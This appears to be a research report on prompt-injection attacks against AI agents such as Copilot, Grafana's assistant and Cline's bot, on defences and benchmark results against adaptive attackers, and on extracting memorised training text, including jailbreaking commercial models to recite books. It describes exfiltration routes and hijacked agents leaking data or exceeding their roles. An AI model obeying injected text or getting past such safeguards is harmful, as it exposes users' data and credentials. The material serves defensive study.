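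Untrusted content can also come from less obvious sources, such as public web forms. In April, Capsule Security showed that text entered in these forms could make business agents leak company data. The agents ran on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to build agents for jobs such as customer service. Microsoft and Salesforce both released fixes, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*.

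In another attack, GrafanaGhost, the injected text arrived through system logs. Grafana is a program for monitoring computer systems, and its AI assistant reads logs that include text from outside requests. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security exploited this to extract financial figures and customer records without any action by a user. Grafana has fixed the flaw. A company listing its sources of untrusted content would probably think of email and websites before its own logs.

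### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel. Each one again began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. They differed in how the data got out, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains:

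| Where Copilot put the data | What sent it to the attacker | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| In the address of an image | Microsoft's Bing service, when it fetched the image | 15 November |
| In a link inside a document it saved | Microsoft's background processing of the file | 11 November |
| In code that it ran | The code itself, despite a block on network access | 17 September |

In the first two attacks, Microsoft's own services made the final request, so a company that watched only its own network might have seen nothing unusual. Microsoft made all three fixes on its servers, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

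Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the similar flaws that Willison listed in June 2025, usually by closing the way out. ReLeak shows the weakness of relying on this. Copilot had gained the ability to create files and run code, and each new ability gave researchers another route to try. Suppose a product has ten possible ways out and each independently has a 5% chance of containing an undiscovered flaw. The chance that at least one is open is

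$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The numbers are invented, and real flaws aren't independent, but the calculation shows why adding features can make a product less safe even if its developer checks each one carefully. Cato attributes ReLeak to the deeper problem that Copilot couldn't reliably separate untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions didn't stop any of the three attacks.

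Closing a way out is still worthwhile, because it stops a known attack whatever the model does. It can take a while, though:

| Flaw | Clicks needed | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | One | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch | One | December 2025 | August 2026 |
| ReLeak | None | July and August 2026 | September to November 2026 |

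A criminal who found one of these flaws independently could have had months to use it. Researchers have good reason to concentrate on Microsoft's products, which are widely used and hold a lot of business data, so the list doesn't show that these products are less secure than others.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Coverage of these flaws often makes research sound like crime. Cato's researchers built the ReLeak attacks and reported them to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports no known use by criminals. Yet the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes ReLeak as a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

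The OECD's incident monitor contains a similar mistake about Copilot Studio and Agentforce. Its AI-generated explanation classifies the flaws as "exploited in practice", but it describes only researchers finding or using them. The phrase "real-world" also causes confusion. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call the exploit the first real-world one of its kind, which is accurate in the sense that the product was in commercial use.

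Evidence of attacks in the wild can show that somebody planted malicious text, that an agent read it, that the agent obeyed it, or that somebody lost data. Web scans can show only the first. Google's scans found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. This is good evidence that attackers are becoming more interested, but a percentage increase doesn't show how many malicious pages there are.

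Freestone goes further, writing that attackers are now using injection against production systems and have stolen data and credentials. He cites Google and the security company Forcepoint, which described ten cases, but he gives no figures and names no victim. He is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells products for controlling access to data, and he argues that companies need this kind of control. His article supports the claim that criminals are trying injection, but it doesn't establish that they have stolen anything with it.

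A stronger case involves Cline, an AI coding tool whose developers used an AI bot to sort bug reports from the public. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, citing Willison's March 2026 account, says that an attacker put a prompt injection in the title of a bug report. The attack led to the theft of the credentials used to publish Cline's software, and then the release of a malicious version.

All three conditions were present, since the bot worked in a system that held secret credentials, read text from strangers, and could run commands. The case also shows that attackers may use stolen data to do something worse. A publishing credential contains no personal information, but whoever has it can send malicious software to the tool's users.

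Cline is the only case here in which injection is reported to have led to theft from a named victim. Such cases may appear rare because some thefts go unnoticed. Freestone argues that ordinary security tools miss these attacks because the agent uses its normal access and sends data through channels it is allowed to use. Criminals may also seldom need injection, since phishing and stolen passwords still work and don't depend on which assistant the victim uses. Prompt injection is also rare in incident databases, but that is consistent with either explanation.

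### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. People sometimes describe the theft as an attack through AI because it involved one of Binance's internal AI tools. It is much larger than any known loss from prompt injection, so it matters whether prompt injection caused it.

Binance published its account of the attack on 3 November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool. *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that they controlled engineers' computers for months and then used the internal AI tool to reach the systems that managed the exchange's wallets. The unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours.

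This account doesn't establish that prompt injection was involved, and the attackers may not have needed it. Somebody who controls an engineer's computer can give an AI tool commands as if they were the engineer. The tool would then be accepting commands from an authorized login, and the fault would lie in the stolen access, as it does when a criminal uses a stolen API key. In a prompt injection attack, the attackers would instead have planted text in a document or message for the tool to read while it was working for someone else.

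Binance's response fits the first explanation. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. Companies normally take these steps after a computer is compromised, though they would probably take them after a prompt injection too.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert said that Binance's own AI tools had become part of the attack. Even without prompt injection, a tool with broad access can help an intruder get from one engineer's computer to far more valuable systems. The Binance theft is therefore better evidence of the danger of excessive agency than of prompt injection.

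## Defences against prompt injection and how well they hold

Vendors fixed EchoLeak and similar flaws mostly by closing the route through which data left the product. Developers can also train the model to ignore injected instructions, filter the text it reads, or limit what it can do after reading that text. Training and filtering have made successful attacks much rarer in recent models, but persistent attackers still get through in some tests. Limits that ordinary software enforces don't depend on the model's judgment, but they make an assistant less useful.

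### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything in a web page or tool result. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources. For instance, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the mailbox, and the training teaches the model to summarise the email without obeying the order. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher one, such as a user's request for a reply in Spanish.

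StruQ and SecAlign are academic defences for a simpler kind of program, which has one trusted instruction and a separate piece of data. StruQ puts each part between reserved markers, and the software deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an outsider can't forge them. The model then trains on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign pairs each such example with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injected text. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second, so the model also learns to avoid obeying injected text.

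StruQ separates instructions from data, like the parameterized queries that solved SQL injection, but it relies on training the model to keep the two separate, and the model can fail to do so.

Companies now use models to generate the attacks they train against. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red while trying to preserve their ability to do legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Those tests also use GPT-Red, so they are better evidence of resistance to familiar kinds of attack than to new ones.

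Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more example attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to recognise that trick without learning to recognise attacks in general.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

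A simpler defence is to mark untrusted text, for example by putting a boundary around it or a special character between its words. Developers then use the system prompt to instruct the model to treat marked text only as data, not as instructions. They can do this with any model, without retraining it. But Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can affect how a model treats it more than the markers do, so marking alone is a weak defence.

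A filter is a separate program that looks for injected instructions before the model acts on the text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, describes filters called probes, which inspect the results of tool calls. Filters, like phishing detectors, have difficulty with false alarms, because ordinary work email is full of instructions. For example, a customer may write "please send the contract by Friday", and the worker may want her assistant to help with it. Filters that look for instructions can also miss false data, as the one Choi and colleagues tested did.

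In a setting called auto mode, Anthropic combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. An attack then has to get past one check on the incoming text and another on the resulting action. Suppose each check misses 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of attacks get past both, but if the same well-disguised attacks fool both checks, up to 20% could. The benefit of a second check therefore depends on how differently it works from the first.

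### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models so that an injected command reaches only a model that can't carry it out. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary, the software stores it under a label such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then use the label to have the software display or send the summary without reading it.

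This design stops a stranger's text from determining which action the assistant takes, but the text can still influence the details. If the worker asks her assistant to send a report to the address in a supplier's email, the quarantined model has to find the address. An injection in the email could make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model could not detect the substitution.

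CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, closes much of this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Suppose the worker asks for the total from a supplier's latest invoice email and wants it sent to Priya in accounts. The privileged model sees this request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program with four steps:

1. Find the latest email from the supplier.
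2. Have the quarantined model extract the total as a number.
3. Look up Priya's address in the company directory.
4. Send the number to that address.

The software opens the email only after this. A hidden sentence in the email about forwarding the mailbox can't add a fifth step to the program. The sentence can't reach the second step as text either, because that step accepts only a number.

As the program runs, the software labels every value with its source and the people who may see it. The total's label shows that it came from an outsider's email, and anything calculated from the total inherits that label. The label on Priya's address shows that it came from the company directory.

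Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. A typical rule might allow the assistant to send a confidential file only to an address that came from the worker or the directory. If the worker asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in the supplier's email, the software finds that an outsider supplied the address, and either blocks the message or asks her to confirm it. The check is ordinary code, so an attacker's instructions can't override it.

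*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits the parts of a computer system that a program can reach. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the model send private data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL's rules apply to each message and depend on its contents.

CaMeL doesn't check whether the data is true. If the invoice email gives a false total, Priya gets a false total.

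Some useful requests no longer work, because the privileged model has to write the program before the email is read. The worker can't tell her assistant to do whatever her manager asks in the latest email, unless the request is on a short list of actions the developer has permitted in advance. Somebody also has to write rules for every tool, and stricter rules prevent more leaks but interrupt the worker with more requests for confirmation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

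The loss of usefulness can be modest. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes an extension of CaMeL to several agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded in one benchmark, and in another the agents' average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately. Both systems were protected, so the comparison doesn't show how much task success drops relative to unprotected agents.

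### Limiting permissions

A company can also give the assistant fewer powers. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested 14 types of attack on a system of six agents. Even with warnings in their system prompts, two thirds of the agents could be made to exceed their role in at least one way, and injections through tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts.

Nandy then added four defences, which together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Giving each agent only the tools for its own role eliminated attacks in which one agent gained another's powers. Cleaning the text that passed between agents reduced indirect injection by 78%. Restricting tools worked better because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, however the attack is worded.

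Meta's "Rule of Two" is a simple guide to setting permissions. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security explained it at a conference covered by Poireault: without human approval, an agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions for data theft in a session. The email assistant breaks the rule because it meets all three, but it would comply if it could write drafts and only the worker could send them.

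Fogel said the rule helps limit damage but is not a complete defence, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the conditions. The rule also covers only one session at a time, so injected text stored in memory and carried into the next session could defeat it.

Permissions have to reflect what an agent can do with an approved tool. Fogel said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list. In other cases, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it.

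Users can also reduce the risk. OpenAI advises them to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access, according to Fortune (2025). An assistant told to answer one supplier's question has less reason to open other messages than one told to deal with the whole inbox, but it can still open them unless the software restricts its access.

### Asking the user first

Many agents ask for approval before they send a message or spend money. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask. It tested the policy in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions:

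| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | With policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal. It made little difference overall to the newer one, and the apparent benefit did not include any reduction in data theft. These tests mostly involved confusing situations, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection. The policy also relies on the model to identify when it needs approval, which an injected instruction might prevent.

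Software can instead refuse to send any message until the user approves it. If the approval screen shows only the model's explanation, that explanation may repeat the model's mistake, as happened with the coding agents that Choi and colleagues deceived. The screen should show the actual recipient and attachments. Even so, a worker who approves dozens of messages a day will probably stop reading them.

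Anthropic's auto mode, now the default in its coding tool Claude Code, uses a classifier to block risky actions. This reduces the need for constant approval, but it also replaces a person's judgment with another model's. Fogel argues that agents act too fast for manual review and that companies need automatic monitoring that can stop agents.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the usual benchmark for comparing these defences. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated applications and 629 security cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Each security case combines an ordinary task with something an attacker wants the agent to do. Researchers measure both how often the attacker succeeds and how many tasks the agent still completes, because a defence that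 makes an agent refuse everything would get a perfect score if they measured only the attacker's success.

The attacks that come with AgentDojo are fixed and well known. Defences that do well against fixed attacks have often done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. PIGuard, a filter made to detect injections, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it. Some defences still gave protection, especially those built into the design of the system.

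A defence can have a 0% attack success rate on a fixed test because it recognises the test's wording. To interpret any attack success rate, a reader needs to know who the attacker was, whether they could adapt, and how many attempts they had.

### Results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. It turned the attacks that worked across several models into a benchmark covering coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. Anthropic used 1,804 of these attacks and OpenAI used 1,810. The results estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

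| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The figure for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from Anthropic's system card, which reports rates between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Anthropic's models ran without their special protection against injection, while OpenAI used a version of Astra with safeguards on. Companies also help choose and publish these tests. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive method from a study of 14 models that isolates one variable at a time, as a fair comparison between models would require.

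Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning:

| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
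|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 looked robust until Shade, the attacker used in the tests, improved. Even with probes defending Fable 5.1, the stronger Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because Shade had trained on the same scenarios and could fail many times without consequences. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may expose them. But the test isn't entirely unrealistic, because anyone can subscribe to a popular product and practise on their own copy.

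Fable 5.1's results also partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a classifier flags a request as possible misuse for hacking, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, which happened with about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have contained easier attacks, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune. The results do show that a safeguard against misuse for hacking can increase the risk from prompt injection.

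The results were much better for agents that browse the web. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 test environments. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with auto mode none did. With zero successes in 110 environments, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the Wilson formula, if the environments are a fair sample. The attacks had also been developed against the older Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

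Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The field is changing quickly, so the September figures, though recent, may already be out of date.

### Why a low success rate can still be unsafe

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

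$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. Even at OpenAI's internal rate of 0.21%, the chance over 100 attempts would be about 19%.

Attempts often aren't independent. Some tasks and settings are much easier to attack than others, so successes cluster. Using the average success rate in the formula then overstates the share of scenarios in which an attacker eventually succeeds. The Fable 5.1 results show how much this can matter:

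| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios breached, by the formula | Scenarios breached, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, no safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 26 of 110 | 10 of 110 |
| Coding, older Shade, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Screen control, with probes | 0.07% | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Because successful attacks cluster in certain settings, the average success rate overstates the risk to a company whose assistant is in a resistant setting and greatly understates it for a company in one of the others.

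An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests, while one whose first failure raises an alarm will do worse. If the attacker sends the same email to a thousand companies that use the same assistant, the attempts may almost all succeed or almost all fail. The expected number of successes is $kp$ whether or not the outcomes are correlated. With $p = 1\%$, that is ten companies on average, but the average could come from a 1% chance that all thousand are compromised at once, which is a very different risk for the assistant's provider than ten separate break-ins.

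### Whether the problem can be solved

Some specialists think developers can't remove the flaw from present models and should assume, when designing systems, that injections will succeed. Fogel and George Chalhoub, a University College London academic quoted in Fortune, blame the mixing of instructions and data. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

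Others are more optimistic about training. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, described it in a post as "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate on the Gray Swan test after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

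The best evidence for this view is how quickly defences have improved. In February 2026, single injection attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer's screen, according to VentureBeat. When attackers had up to 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. By September, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in a similar test. The attackers and conditions may have changed, so the exact improvement is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss.

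The best evidence on the other side comes from Opus 5. After training, known attacks rarely succeeded against it, but those low rates didn't carry over to a better attacker. Its attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 4.8% in September, after the benchmark had gained new scenarios and attacks and the test conditions had changed. The stronger Shade attacker then succeeded in about nine out of ten attacks on coding tasks.

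Whether an attack success rate is low enough also depends on how much harm each successful attack does. If attackers send 10,000 injected emails and 0.1% work, ten succeed. Ten misleading summaries might be tolerable, but ten unauthorised payments or stolen mailboxes probably wouldn't be. Training can therefore be enough for an assistant with little power. For one that can move money or send out confidential files, the evidence favours adding limits outside the model as well. Anthropic and OpenAI both add such safeguards to their products.

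CaMeL and similar systems also need harder testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes testing them against attackers who know their rules and adapt to them. The paper treats the outcome as unknown. Systems that withstand these attacks would be a real advance on filters and training, but failure would mean that researchers had again trusted defences tested only against weak attacks.

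## Training data that models memorise and repeat

A model can leak text from its training data, and an attacker may only need to ask it questions. Stealing data by prompt injection, by contrast, requires an assistant that can read the data and send it out. Researchers have recovered almost all the text of a few famous books from some models, but little or nothing from most of the books they tried. Phone numbers and other personal details are generally harder to recover, because most of them appear far less often in the training data than famous books do.

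### What counts as memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct it, exactly or almost exactly, from the model. Extraction means prompting the model so that it outputs the passage, which is evidence of memorisation. A failed attempt proves little, because another prompt might have worked. Both terms concern text held in the model's weights, so they don't cover leaks of text that a user typed or a company's software retrieved.

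The standard test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether its output matches the other 50 exactly. The test usually uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, so a match by chance is very unlikely in most prose.

Some text is so predictable that a model can produce it without having been trained on it. Stanford AI Lab reports that the model Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as in a passage that appears once in its training data. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that passage, produced the same text. Proving memorisation therefore requires some idea of what the model would have written without the passage.

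Memorisation is also different from knowing a fact. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completing a San Francisco street address with the correct postcode. This is harmless if many web pages contain the postcode. The researchers worried more about text that appears in very few documents. They call a string "$k$-eidetic memorised" if the model can output it and at most $k$ training documents contain it. A private phone number with $k = 1$ is much more serious than a postcode with $k = 10{,}000$.

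A paraphrase doesn't count as extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and much the same events, but no long passage matched the book. Copyright law can still cover such text, because it protects more than exact wording.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in the training set. The attacker already has the text and learns only whether the developer used it. That can still be sensitive, for instance if everyone whose data is in the training set was a patient at the same clinic.

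### Repetition, model size and longer prompts

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for a text $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

$$L = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss is lowest when the model gives every token of the training text a probability of 1, which would require memorising all of it. In practice, most passages appear too few times to be memorised, and the model mainly learns patterns that help it predict many texts. If a passage appears 500 times, each copy pushes the weights towards its exact wording. Larger models also have more capacity to memorise such passages.

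Before 2020, many specialists thought that large models memorised very little, because the models predicted new text almost as well as their training text. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can do this and still memorise particular passages. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and looked for samples that it assigned a much higher probability than a comparison model did. Of the 1,800 samples they checked, more than 600 were exact training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers.

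*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured what makes extraction more likely. The researchers tested GPT-Neo models on passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection of text on which the models had trained. Passages that appeared more often were easier to extract, and each tenfold increase in model size raised the share they could extract by 19 percentage points. Only a small part of the extraction was due to the text being predictable, since GPT-2, which had trained on different data, completed about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

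Longer prompts also led models to repeat more memorised text. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. A short phrase can occur in thousands of documents with different continuations, while a full page usually identifies one document. Without that page, an attacker may fail to extract memorised text, but an auditor looking for leaks may also miss it.

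The researchers deliberately included many heavily repeated passages in the sample, so these percentages don't describe training data in general. They estimated that a model with 6 billion weights had memorised at least 1% of the whole Pile.

These comparisons used text that happened to be repeated. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) ran a controlled experiment, inserting chosen texts into the training data between 0 and 256 times. More repetition again led to more memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The finished model had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, and it memorised more when all the copies were in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

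### Books in open-weight models

Authors who sue AI companies often describe models as copying machines, while the companies describe them as collections of statistical patterns. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan et al., 2025) tested both descriptions on 17 models and looked closely at 50 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that some developers have used for training.

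Starting a new test about every 10 characters, they gave the model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

$$p = \prod_{i=51}^{100} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Even if the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, $p$ is only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$. A $p$ of 50% therefore indicates very strong memorisation. The table shows how much of a book could be extracted at three levels of probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta over the training of its Llama models.

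| Model and book | $p$ at least 50% | $p$ at least 10% | $p$ at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, first *Harry Potter* book | 43.3% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| Llama 1 65B, first *Harry Potter* book | 4.4% | 15.0% | 25.5% |
| Pythia 12B, first *Harry Potter* book | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. The researchers got it to reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from only the first line, with differences mostly in formatting and spelling. It had also memorised almost all of *1984* and *The Great Gatsby*.

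Size doesn't explain these differences on its own. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorised far less of *Harry Potter*, and a DeepSeek model with 67 billion weights memorised even less.

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found that more popular books were easier to extract from Llama 3 models, probably because they appear more often in the training data. The Hubble experiment supports this explanation. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, their models memorised both to a similar degree.

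### How many tries extraction takes

Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a memorised passage once and something else the next time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how many tries an attacker would need. The formula for repeated prompt injection attempts applies here too. If the passage appears with probability $p$ in each independent try, seeing it at least once with probability $q$ takes $n$ tries, where

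$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

In one example, Pythia 12B produced a training passage with a probability of 16.2%. At that rate, it takes $\ln(0.05)/\ln(0.838) \approx 17$ tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage. Greedy decoding would never have produced it, because one of its tokens was only the second most probable at that point.

| Probability per try | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
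|---|---|---|
| 35.2% (a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 1 30B) | 2 | 7 |
| 16.2% (the Pythia example) | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the model has at least a 0.01% probability of producing it. They calculate this probability directly from an open model instead of making 30,000 tries. For 50 exact tokens, even 0.01% is far higher than chance, so it is good evidence of memorisation but weak evidence of what an ordinary user will see.

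To see a memorised passage, an ordinary user would also have to supply the right prompt. Suppose one conversation in a million contains the necessary 50 tokens, and the model then continues with the passage 1% of the time. The passage would appear in one conversation in 100 million. A service with a billion conversations would still show it about ten times, but a particular user would almost certainly never see it. An attacker is more likely to extract the passage because they can choose the prompt and repeat it. They can also check some results, such as a credit card number, elsewhere.

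Tests that require an exact match can miss text that a model has almost memorised. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, found that partial memorisation was much more common than exact memorisation. They recovered some passages in which greedy decoding got one or two of ten tokens wrong. However, a model can guess many tokens of a text it has never seen, so a partial match is weaker evidence of memorisation than an exact one.

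### Books in commercial models

Companies train their chatbots not to recite copyrighted text and often also filter the output. Ahmed and colleagues tested these safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue.

They compared the output with the book by finding runs of identical words and joining runs separated by only a few differences. They discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, since a short match could be a coincidence. The score is

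$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in the remaining passages}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
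| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers first had to jailbreak Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, while a plain request worked on the other two. All four models are now old, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the models, because each score comes from a single run and the runs used different settings. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter.

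Most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book, even though the researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and no model could continue it.

### What book results imply for personal data

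How well a model can reproduce the first *Harry Potter* book is a poor guide to how well it has memorised somebody's phone number. The book is copied and quoted all over the internet, while a private number may appear on one page. A phone number is easier to reproduce in one respect, because it is much shorter than a book passage. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it will complete a ten-token number 35% of the time but a 50-token passage only 0.5% of the time. But digits follow no pattern that would help the model, and Stanford AI Lab found that text without structure is harder to memorise.

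*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested how often models repeat personal data, using 483 real, hand-checked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile. Given up to 80 tokens of the text before each item, Pythia 6.9B completed 13.6% of the items exactly. The rate was 20% for email addresses (42 of 214), 14% for IP addresses (18 of 127) and 4% for phone numbers (6 of 142). A much smaller Pythia model, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7% of all items.

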